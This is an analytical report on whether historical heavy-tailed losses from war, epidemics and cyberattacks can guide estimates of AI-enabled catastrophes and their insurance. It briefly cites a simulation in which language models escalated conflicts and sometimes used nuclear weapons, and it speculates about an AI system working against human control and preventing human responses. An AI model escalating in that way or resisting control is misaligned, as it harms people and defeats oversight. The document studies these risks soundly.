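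The number of vulnerable machines limits how far a self-spreading attack can grow, though attacks usually stop earlier because firms patch or disconnect their machines. Windows runs on more than a billion devices, so for a flaw in Windows this limit is far larger than any recorded attack. Testing whether total costs follow a power law up to the limit would require the total cost of each of many self-spreading attacks, which databases organised by company do not provide.

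## Whether the historical tails apply to disasters enabled by AI

The argument for applying the historical estimates to AI is that if AI helps people start wars, release pathogens or break into computers, the resulting disasters will still grow through fighting, infection or shared software. Whatever made the historical tails heavy would still be present, so the new disasters should have roughly the same tail index. Few writers state this argument in full, but parts of it appear in work on AI risk and on insurance.

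In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt sorts the drivers of past catastrophes into large natural events, new self-replicating organisms and coordinated groups of people. He reasons that something must either start out large or be able to grow, for example by copying itself or coordinating, to have a global impact. In his view, AI could make other disasters worse, for example through economic unrest, and it also resembles past causes of disaster because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and learn to coordinate.

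There is reason to reuse a historical tail index only when AI helps to cause the same kind of disaster. If AI helps to start an ordinary war, for example, the record of past wars is relevant to how large that war becomes. A mere resemblance, such as the ability of both AI and pathogens to replicate, means that AI could spread widely, but we can't infer from it how quickly larger events become rarer.

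Some risk modellers borrow distributions openly. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from the known losses of a similar system without AI and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure. The combined distribution is

F(t) = (1 − ε) F_old(t) + ε F_extreme(t),

where the extreme part can be a generalized Pareto distribution. Experts choose ε and the shape parameter ξ by judgement, and adjust them as data arrive. But if they choose a ξ of one or more, the mean is infinite however small ε is. With ξ at 0.5, the extreme part has a mean of twice its scale parameter, and with ξ at 0.9 the mean is ten times the scale. The experts' choice of ξ therefore decides the very thing that the borrowed data cannot show.

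Insurers face the same problem. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the cyber-risk modelling company CyberCube, give insurers a framework of six families of AI events. But AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* argues that pricing requires a stable record of damages, which a new and fast-moving technology lacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, also from AI Frontiers, describes a debate over whether insurance can work for the most advanced AI. Sceptics note that even cyber insurance is still immature after two decades, while others would use products already developed for climate risk, such as catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors.

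### Four things that AI could change

AI could change how often events start, how large they typically are, the tail index, or the largest possible loss. These changes have very different effects. If r events a year exceed the threshold u, the expected number a year that exceed a larger size x is approximately

N(x) = r (u/x)^α,

as long as x is well below the largest possible loss M. At α = 0.6, an event ten times larger is about a quarter as likely, and at α = 1.2 it is about one-sixteenth as likely.

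Doubling the frequency of events doubles N(x) at every size. Doubling the size of every event multiplies N(x) by 2^α, which is about 1.5 at α = 0.6 and 2.3 at α = 1.2. Doubling the frequency therefore raises N(x) more than doubling the sizes when α is below one, and less when α is above one.

The table applies each change to an invented baseline with an index of 0.6 and a largest possible loss one million times the threshold. The entries are multiples of the baseline.

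| Change | Events over 100 times the threshold | Events over 10,000 times the threshold | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many events | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Every event twice as large, same maximum | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Index falls from 0.6 to 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Largest possible loss ten times higher | 1.0 | 1.05 | 2.5 |

A higher frequency soon shows up in the data, but the changes in the last two rows are much harder to detect. With Hill's estimator, it takes about 140 events above the threshold to have an even chance of distinguishing an index of 0.5 from 0.6. A higher maximum can go undetected until an event exceeds the old maximum.

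Nuclear weapons, for example, increased the worst-case damage from war, as Steinhardt points out. No war since 1945 has involved a nuclear exchange, so the death tolls since then don't reflect that increase. A distribution fitted to those death tolls would be the same whether the worst possible war could kill a hundred million people or several billion.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

Of the three domains, only cyberattacks have had enough recent events to look for a change. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were using software that directs AI agents and was meant for authorised security testing. The software works quickly, searches exhaustively and costs little to run, but it exploits no new kinds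 of weakness. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This describes a rise in frequency, and the NCSC gave no figures for losses. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expected AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws.

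The description may already be out of date. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the test contained no planted flaw. Models that can break into a well-defended network on their own could change the size of attacks as well as their number.

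Japan has better data on size. Companies there must report breaches to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission's *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorized Access* groups the reports by the number of people affected. The percentages below are shares of the reports with a known size.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Known size | Over 100,000 people | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |
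|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–August | 961 | 905 | 41 (4.5%) | 14 (1.5%) | 1 |
| September | 303 | 246 | 17 (6.9%) | 5 (2.0%) | 1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 633 | 45 (7.1%) | 22 (3.5%) | 4 |

Reports rose roughly eightfold, from about 6 a day in April–August to 52 a day in October. Reports of breaches affecting more than a million people rose about fifteenfold. Most of that increase came from the rise in total reports, but the share of very large breaches rose too.

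The rise in the share is less certain than it looks. If the reports were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 1.5 and 3.5 percent about once in 70 comparisons. But the size was still unknown for 197 of the October reports. If all the breaches of unknown size were small, the shares would be 1.5 and 2.7 percent, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 14 comparisons. The reports are also not independent, because a company and its contractor may both report the same breach.

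The counts also give a rough estimate of the tail index between 100,000 and a million people: 0.47 ± 0.09 in April–August and 0.31 ± 0.07 in October. The difference could easily be due to chance, and both values are close to those Eling and colleagues found for exposed records in US data. If the index had stayed at 0.4, a roughly threefold increase in breach size would explain the higher share of breaches affecting more than 100,000 people. The data are therefore consistent with breaches becoming much more frequent and perhaps moderately larger, with no clear change in the index.

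The curve steepens above a million people. Only 6 of the 41 breaches of that size from April to mid-October exceeded ten million, which corresponds to an index of about 0.83. One reason could be that a Japanese company cannot lose the data of many more people than live in Japan. The year's largest leak involved about 53 million records held by the delivery company Sagawa Express, according to a Tokyo Shoko Research count reported in *Leaks of Personal Information in 2026* (Imai, 2026).

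The counts do not record which tools attackers used, so it is uncertain how much of the surge AI caused. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that attackers used AI to find targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *Similar Cyberattacks May Continue* (2026). The attackers searched publicly accessible web systems exhaustively and stole personal data soon after getting in.

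Some of the apparent rise in frequency may be a rise in size, because one large attack can be counted as a separate incident at each company it affects. An attack on 13 November on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, caused data breaches at about 2,200 companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that breaches at such service providers numbered fewer than ten a month until the summer and reached 52 in November.

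There is less evidence on financial losses. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) reports a sharp jump in the number of claims. *Coalition* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the insurer Coalition expects more email and payment fraud, which would also make claims more frequent. On size, *US Cyber Insurance Market Grows as Large-Business Claim Severity Doubles* (Beinsure, 2026) puts the severity of claims from large US businesses at $4.4 million, twice the earlier figure, but a few very large claims could account for the increase.

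More frequent events can also make each one more severe, because responders run out of capacity. In late October, the Israeli security company Sygnia reached the limit of the breaches it could handle, and *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that security firms were turning victims away. A victim who waits longer for help will often lose more. Hospitals have the same problem in a pandemic. An analyst who raises the frequency of events in a model without raising their sizes may therefore underestimate the total harm.

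### Epidemics and deliberate release

No known epidemic has come from AI-assisted work, so biology has no counts comparable to the Japanese ones. The available evidence is about what AI models can do. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons.

Help of that kind would mainly raise frequency, by increasing the number of people able to try. Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years. If people caused even one more every 400 years, the total risk of such an epidemic would double. Eighty years without a human-caused case would not rule out that rate, because the probability of seeing none in that time would still be about 82 percent.

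AI could also help experts design a pathogen worse than natural ones, which would raise the typical or maximum size of epidemics. Past epidemics provide little evidence about that possibility because they mostly began when a natural pathogen happened to reach people, whereas someone who releases a pathogen deliberately can choose it for the harm it does. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, the far tail depends on an assumed range of fatality rates for natural influenza, capped at 29 percent, and an engineered virus would not have to stay within that range.

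Once a deliberate epidemic is spreading from person to person, it would face many of the same obstacles as a natural one, because survivors often become immune and frightened people avoid contact. The historical distribution may therefore be a better guide to mid-sized deliberate epidemics than to the largest ones, which account for most of the expected deaths.

### War and escalation

AI could make wars more frequent by causing the economic unrest that Steinhardt mentions. In the data of Spagat and colleagues, about 1.34 wars started per year up to 1950 and 0.8 per year afterwards. A return to the earlier rate would make wars of every size about 1.7 times as frequent, even with the same tail index.

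The larger concern is that AI could change how wars escalate. In Clauset and colleagues' model, a war's yearly deaths grow or shrink by random factors, and versions that apply two or three factors a year fit the historical wars about equally well. If AI sped up military decisions, wars might go through more of these rounds of escalation in the same time. But the historical record is not enough to determine how many rounds a year to expect without AI, so it is not a good baseline for measuring any speed-up.

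In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) placed language models in charge of eight fictional countries. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. This is a reason to be cautious about giving AI such authority, but it is weak evidence about the tail. The simulation had no human leaders who could refuse an order, and today's models are very different from those of 2024. The researchers also scored escalation by type of action, which cannot be converted into deaths.

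### What AI incident databases contain

Fitting a distribution directly to losses caused by AI would avoid the need for a reference class. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, contained 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It has more events than the lists of wars and epidemics, but its severity data do not allow a comparable fit.

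*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which gives each incident 30 severity ratings covering different harms. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank harms by severity without measuring how much worse one is than another. Replacing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would preserve their order but greatly change the Hill estimate.

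The recorded harms are also mostly small. In data on self-driving vehicles, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds that 96 percent of incidents were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial". A severity-weighted count rises slightly over time, but the trend is only marginally significant (p = 0.078) and depends on weights the researchers chose.

Insurance claims do not supply the missing data. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. The insurer Allianz thinks most AI losses are recorded under other categories, such as cyber and product liability. If so, the effect of AI will first appear as a change in existing cyber records, which will not distinguish it from other causes.

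The MIT data give limited support to the idea that AI harms come through familiar routes. The largest category, malicious actors, accounts for 567 of the 1,498 incidents. But 314 fall under AI safety problems, failures and limitations, a category with no obvious counterpart in records of war, disease or crime. These proportions may not hold for catastrophes, because the database contains none.

### Adversaries, defences and loss of control

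One objection to applying historical tails to AI-enabled disasters is that deliberate adversaries adapt to defences and look for the most damaging target. This objection is strongest for epidemics, because wars and hacking have always involved deliberate adversaries and their records already include the effects of strategy. The head of the NCSC has blamed hostile states for 75 percent of cyberattacks on UK infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

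More thorough planning need not change the tail index either. Suppose an attacker compares n independent possible attacks and carries out the one that would do the most damage. If each would exceed size x with a small probability S(x), the chosen one exceeds it with probability

1 − [1 − S(x)]^n ≈ n S(x).

Choosing the most damaging of n possible attacks makes very large attacks n times as likely in the far tail but leaves the tail index unchanged. At α = 0.6, choosing from ten attacks has the same effect on the tail as making every attack about 46 times larger. An AI agent that searches thousands of networks could therefore cause far more damage without changing the index. This result fails if AI enables attacks unlike any in the original distribution.

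New defences could mean that the historical tails overstate the danger. Antibiotics have already made plague far less dangerous, and the NCSC's head says AI helps defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever. But Martin reports that David Chismon, also of the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

Defences may also lower the tail index even as they reduce the risk. If basic security stops most small attacks but a smaller share of large ones, large attacks will make up a higher proportion of those that succeed. For example, if the share of attacks that get through doubles with each tenfold increase in size, an index of 0.9 falls to 0.6, even though successful attacks of every size have become rarer. A falling index after 2026 would therefore not by itself show that AI had made cyberattacks more dangerous.

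Loss of control to an AI system is the hardest case to fit into a reference class. Wars end when governments are exhausted or negotiate, and epidemics slow as people become immune or change their behaviour. An AI system working against human control might anticipate such responses and prevent them. We have no historical event from which to estimate how likely that is or how far the damage would spread.

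Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, nevertheless compares AI with other things that people have argued could cause extinction, including asteroids, supernovae and biological attacks, the last extrapolated with a power law. Estimates of the odds of extinction in this reference class range from zero to 0.056 percent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 0.0054 percent, about 15 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.00037 percent. Freitas Groff argues that these comparisons are useful because the case for extreme AI risk rests largely on intuitive arguments, but lists an objection to another reference class, based on intelligent species, that superhuman AI may be different in kind.

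### Extrapolating to human extinction

Some researchers extrapolate from the war record to estimate the chance of a war that causes human extinction. Bear Braumoeller's power law gives a 3 in 10,000 chance that a war causes at least eight billion battle deaths. Partly on that basis, Stephen Clare estimated about a 1 percent chance of an extinction-level war this century.

Clauset's fit gives almost the same probability per war. At the historical rate of new wars, it implies about a 1.7 percent chance per century of a war that kills eight billion people. That chance falls to about 0.25 percent if the tail index is two standard errors higher, and rises to about 12 percent if it is two standard errors lower. The calculation also extrapolates to a war about 480 times as deadly as the largest in the data. Because it uses battle deaths, which are at best a rough substitute for all deaths, it would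 literally require eight billion people to die as soldiers, which is impossible.

Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction* reaches the opposite conclusion. Grilo divided yearly combatant deaths for 1816–2014, from the Correlates of War dataset, by world population. In the worst year, the deaths were 0.15 percent of the population. He used yearly deaths because a war that killed eight billion people over a century would not cause extinction if births continued. He then fitted up to 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years and took the median of the 100 best fits. His preferred estimate of the annual chance that a war causes extinction is about 6 in 100 trillion.

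The choice of distribution accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. Grilo's Pareto fit gives 0.0122 percent a year, close to the 0.0124 percent that Clare's figure implies. His generalized Pareto fit gives exactly zero because its negative shape parameter implies a largest possible loss. He prefers thinner tails because deaths cannot exceed the world population and the observed tail bends downward.

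These fits are weak evidence. The worst tenth of 199 years is only about 20 observations, and Grilo grouped them into a histogram, setting the number of bins to the square root of the number of observations. Many different curves can match the resulting four or five bins almost perfectly. He also fitted the distributions to the logarithms of the yearly deaths, although the theorem that justifies the generalized Pareto distribution applies to excesses in the deaths themselves, as he acknowledges in a footnote. Because he used logarithms, his Pareto fit is not an ordinary power law for deaths, so its agreement with Clare's figure is probably a coincidence.

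Clauset, who commented on a draft, objected that the largest events are the most affected by chance, so a downward bend can appear even when the true distribution is a power law. He also warned that a high R², Grilo's measure of fit, does not indicate a good fit to heavy-tailed data. He thought it would be better to test which distributions are plausible, combine them and carry their uncertainty through to the final estimate. He called such calculations "fun, but they are not science", and would not trust the result even with this approach.

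Grilo's use of the median hides how uncertain his results are. Among 102 distributions with an R² of at least 99.7 percent, the annual probability of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7 percent, and it exceeded 1 percent for five of them. A simple average over all 102 would therefore be at least 0.19 percent a year, about 30 billion times his preferred estimate. That average is not credible either, because a few poorly constrained fits determine it.

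Another method is to extrapolate to a very large death toll and then guess the chance that it leads to extinction. Grilo cites Millett (2017), which assumed that 10 percent of biological attacks killing more than five billion people would eventually lead to extinction. He objects that people tend to choose probabilities between 1 and 99 percent for events they do not understand. The criticism is fair, but extending a fitted curve from five billion deaths to extinction is also a guess. Whether the survivors could recover depends on food, disease and social order, and death tolls do not measure these.

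Grilo concludes that it would take extraordinary evidence to justify believing that an AI-enabled, biological or nuclear war has a decent chance of causing extinction. But his starting probability is extremely low only if the thin-tailed distributions are almost certainly right. Giving his Pareto fit a weight of 1 percent raises the annual probability to at least one in a million, about 20 million times his preferred estimate.

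## Averages, pooling and insurance when the index is near or below one

An insurer normally estimates the expected loss, adds a margin, and relies on having many customers to keep the average claim close to the estimate. If AI harms have a tail index at or below one, this method fails for unlimited cover, because the expected loss is infinite and adding customers can increase the insurer's risk instead of reducing it.

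### Premiums and cost-benefit figures

A premium based on the average of past losses depends mostly on the largest loss so far. In the information sector of the Advisen data, a single $5 billion loss makes such a premium about 2.6 times what it would be without that loss.

A sample average can also be far below the true mean. Cirillo and Taleb simulated 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8, a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 100 million. The true mean is about 5,940, but the average of their sample was 3,516. Raising the maximum tenfold would increase the true mean to about 9,650, so the premium would have to rise by more than 60 percent. Yet a new sample of 1,000 losses would have less than a 2 percent chance of including one above the old maximum.

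Insurers often estimate expected losses by averaging many simulated years. Chen and Wang point out that this method fails for an infinite-mean model because the simulated average grows without limit, so using more computing power to simulate more years does not help.

Regulators who weigh costs against benefits face the same difficulty. If a rule prevents a tenth of AI incidents of every size, its benefit is a tenth of the expected loss, which depends on the assumed maximum. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that standard economic analysis breaks down for this reason when the tail is extremely heavy, with climate change as his main example. But regulators can make some decisions without knowing the mean. A rule that prevents a fifth of incidents of every size is better than an equally costly rule that prevents a tenth, whatever the maximum.

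### Why sharing losses can increase risk

Suppose ten firms each face one loss from the same Pareto distribution, and agree to pay a tenth of the total each. A firm's share exceeds a very large amount x mainly when one of the ten losses exceeds 10x. The probability of that is about

10 × (u/10x)^α = 10^(1−α) × (u/x)^α.

The last factor is the probability that a firm's own loss would exceed x. At α = 0.6, sharing losses among ten firms therefore makes a very large loss per member about 2.5 times as likely. One firm's loss must be ten times larger for each member to lose the same amount, which makes it only about four times rarer, but any of the ten firms could have such a loss. For example, a firm on its own has a 0.4 percent chance of losing more than 10,000 times the threshold, while a member of the ten-firm pool has a 1 percent chance and a member of a hundred-firm pool has about a 2.5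 percent chance.

This approximation applies only to very large losses. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that, for any amount above the minimum loss, a member's share of the pooled losses is more likely to exceed that amount than the member's own loss would be. Anyone who prefers smaller losses is therefore better off not sharing, whatever their attitude to risk.

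For two losses with α = 1 and a minimum of 1, the proof is short. Their average exceeds x whenever at least one of them exceeds 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The probability of this is

1 − [1 − 1/(2x − 1)]² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)²,

which is greater than 1/x, the probability that a single loss exceeds x, for every x above 1. To extend the result to smaller values of α, raise each loss to the power 1/α. This stretches large losses more than small ones, so the average of the stretched losses is at least as large as the stretched average, and the pool still comes out worse.

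### What the theorem assumes

The losses must have the same distribution, which can be Pareto with an index of at most one or generalized Pareto with a ξ of at least one. They must also be independent or weakly negatively dependent, meaning that a small loss for one firm makes small losses for the others less likely. The result still holds if each loss occurs only when a rare event triggers it, even if one event triggers them all.

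Other work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, show that firms are worse off the more evenly they spread their exposure, and extend this result to some positively dependent losses. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension to Pareto losses with different distributions.

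Positive dependence usually makes pooling less useful, but here it can make pooling less harmful. If all ten firms always suffer identical losses, for instance because they use the same faulty AI model, each member's share equals its own loss. Pooling then has no effect, which is better for the members than the 2.5-fold increase it causes when losses are independent.

The theorem is about each member's risk, so it does not imply that society should avoid pools. Sharing leaves the total damage unchanged and can make more money available to victims. If ten firms with equal wealth share their losses without limit, a single loss has to be ten times as large to exhaust the available money. At α = 0.6, victims of any given disaster are about a quarter as likely to face a shortfall, but each firm is 2.5 times as likely to go bankrupt. A regulator might reasonably accept that trade, though the firms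 have a strong reason to oppose it.

### Finite means and capped losses

With a finite mean, pooling cannot be worse at every loss size, because a member's share of the pooled losses has the same expected value as the member's own loss. But the benefit may be small. When ten firms share their losses, each firm's chance of a very large loss falls by only 37 percent at α = 1.2 and 11 percent at α = 1.05.

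Pooling can even be harmful across the whole range of losses that matters in practice. If ten firms faced money losses distributed like epidemic deaths in Corral's log-normal fit, which has a finite mean, sharing them would raise each firm's chance of paying more than 10 million from 6.8 percent to about 15 percent. Whether α is slightly above or below one therefore matters less to a pool than how steeply the tail falls at loss sizes its members can survive.

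A cap on each loss has a similar effect. In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) show that equal sharing among n firms remains worse for amounts up to the cap divided by n. Above that level, sharing can help, because several firms would have to suffer enormous losses together. Suppose ten firms each suffer a loss of at least $1 million, with α = 0.6 and a cap of $10 billion:

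| Loss per firm | Chance if each firm bears its own loss | Chance if ten firms share |
|---|---|---|
| over $1 billion | 1.6% | about 4% |
| over $2 billion | 1.0% | about 0.1% |

The pool is worse for firms that $1 billion would ruin, and much better for firms that could survive that but not $2 billion.

An ordinary insurer has a far lower cap and a far larger pool. With 10,000 policies that each pay at most $1 million, the cap divided by n is $100. The theorem then has no practical effect, and claims average out if they are independent.

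Chen and colleagues also modelled a market in which firms can trade their losses. Firms with infinite-mean losses may swap whole losses but never share them, whereas firms with finite-mean losses prefer to share. Firms with infinite-mean losses and outsiders can both gain if the firms transfer losses to outsiders who have none of their own and can tolerate more risk. Buying insurance from a well-capitalised outsider can therefore make sense even when forming a mutual pool does not.

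### What banks did with infinite-mean fits

Banks faced this problem in the 2000s, when regulators began to require capital against operational losses, such as fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. Moscadelli (2004), in *The modelling of operational risk*, analysed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. The estimated shape parameter ξ was above one in six of the eight business lines. The highest estimate was 1.39, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.72. Chen and colleagues count two of the six estimates as significantly above one, while Cirillo and Taleb count three.

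Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) discussed what infinite-mean fits meant for diversification and risk management in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*. A single loss could ruin a bank, and one business line with an infinite mean loss was enough to make the whole bank's mean loss infinite.

The fits implied very large capital requirements. *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007) gives the example of a bank with $100 billion in assets and 500 losses a year above $10,000. With an index of one, the bank would need about $5 billion to cover its losses in all but one year in a thousand. If Moscadelli's lowest index applied to all losses above $10,000, it would need more than $800 billion, over eight times its assets.

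To get a usable number, Moscadelli replaced the infinite average of losses above a high level with their median. Cirillo and Taleb later kept the average but assumed that no bank could lose more than $100 billion. For corporate finance, their average was ten times Moscadelli's median, and halving the assumed maximum reduced that average by 13 percent.

De Fontnouvelle and colleagues studied data from six large banks and argued that the tails were not as heavy as they first appeared. They used a regression method that corrects for small-sample bias and obtained capital estimates of 5 to 9 percent of the typical bank's minimum requirement. But they had only one year of data from each bank and could not reject a log-normal distribution.

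*A Tale of Tails* (Dutta and Perry, 2006) compared several models on data from seven institutions. Some models that fitted the losses well implied capital of more than 100 percent of assets. Fits based on extreme value theory gave reasonable capital estimates for only two institutions and were very sensitive to the threshold. Dutta and Perry preferred the g-and-h distribution, a flexible four-parameter model that gave a median capital estimate of 0.79 percent of assets.

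Their choice is hard to evaluate because one of their criteria was that the capital figure be realistic, which they defined as less than 3 percent of assets. A capital requirement of eight times a bank's assets is good evidence that the model allows for losses that are too large, since the bank cannot lose that much, but it doesn't show that 0.79 percent is enough. The models also remained unstable, and *Bank capital for operational risk* reports that small changes in the data could change their output dramatically. Regulators eventually replaced banks' own models with a single standard formula.

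### How policy limits make insurance possible

Cyber insurers have avoided much of this difficulty by promising to pay only limited amounts. If a policy covers each loss in full up to a limit c, the expected payout per loss is

u + u^α [c^(1−α) − u^(1−α)] / (1 − α),

which is finite for any α. The table gives the result in millions of dollars for losses of at least $1 million.

| Policy limit | α = 0.6 | α = 0.9 | α = 1.2 |
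|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| $100 million | 14.3 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| $10 billion | 98 | 16.1 | 5.2 |
| none | infinite | infinite | 6.0 |

Confusing an index of 0.6 with one of 1.2 changes the expected payout by a factor of 1.7 if the policy limit is $10 million, and by a factor of 19 if it is $10 billion. An insurer with a low limit can therefore set a fair premium without knowing whether the mean is finite.

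Even with a limit on each policy, an insurer may have to pay many claims at once. If one software flaw affected all 10,000 customers in the earlier example, the insurer could owe $10 billion. Insurers use exclusions to reduce this danger. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks severe enough to impair a country's ability to function. Limits and exclusions keep the insurer's losses manageable by leaving the largest losses with customers, victims or governments.

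### Insurance for AI

Insurers have taken a similar approach to AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's launched a policy that covers legal claims and other losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. These products mainly cover failures of particular systems at particular companies, and their limits keep the expected payout finite.

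In late 2025, several other large insurers, including WR Berkley, asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers have good reason to fear that one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, whatever the tail index of the individual losses.

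Proposals for catastrophic AI risk depend more on the mean. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory liability insurance for dangerous systems, and punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the risk of a disaster too large to compensate. Cristian Trout proposed in the same year that governments indemnify AI developers against uninsurable risks and charge them fees based on expert estimates of those risks. Both proposals aim to make developers pay for expected harm before a catastrophe happens. If α is one or less, the right amount depends on the assumed maximum harm, so experts would have to agree on that maximum as well as on the probability.

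A fund can avoid estimating the mean by collecting money after a disaster, as US nuclear operators do. They buy $500 million of private cover for each site, and if an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. About $16 billion is available in total. Chen and colleagues cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for the tail index of nuclear accident losses, so a pool can operate even where the fitted mean is infinite. It works because contributions are capped and the public bears the losses above the cap.

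The same scheme would be harder to run for AI. There are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors, so each developer would have to promise much more to raise the same amount. A catastrophe might also damage the whole industry just when developers had to pay into the fund.

| Arrangement | What has to be estimated | Needs a finite mean? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with a fixed limit | expected payout up to the limit | no |
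| Catastrophe bond with a fixed payout | chance of the event that triggers payment | no |
| Fund that collects a capped amount after a disaster | members' ability to pay | no |
| Prepaid fund for all losses | total expected loss | yes |
| Fees or damages equal to expected harm | expected harm, including catastrophes | yes |
| Compulsory cover without a limit | total expected loss | yes |

An arrangement that does not need a finite mean can still be very hard to price. Suppose a catastrophe bond pays out when an AI incident costs more than $10 billion, and the smallest incidents cost $1 million. The chance that a given incident triggers payment is 0.4 percent if α is 0.6, but only 0.0016 percent if α is 1.2. The fair price therefore differs by a factor of about 250, and no record of AI losses is good enough to narrow that range.
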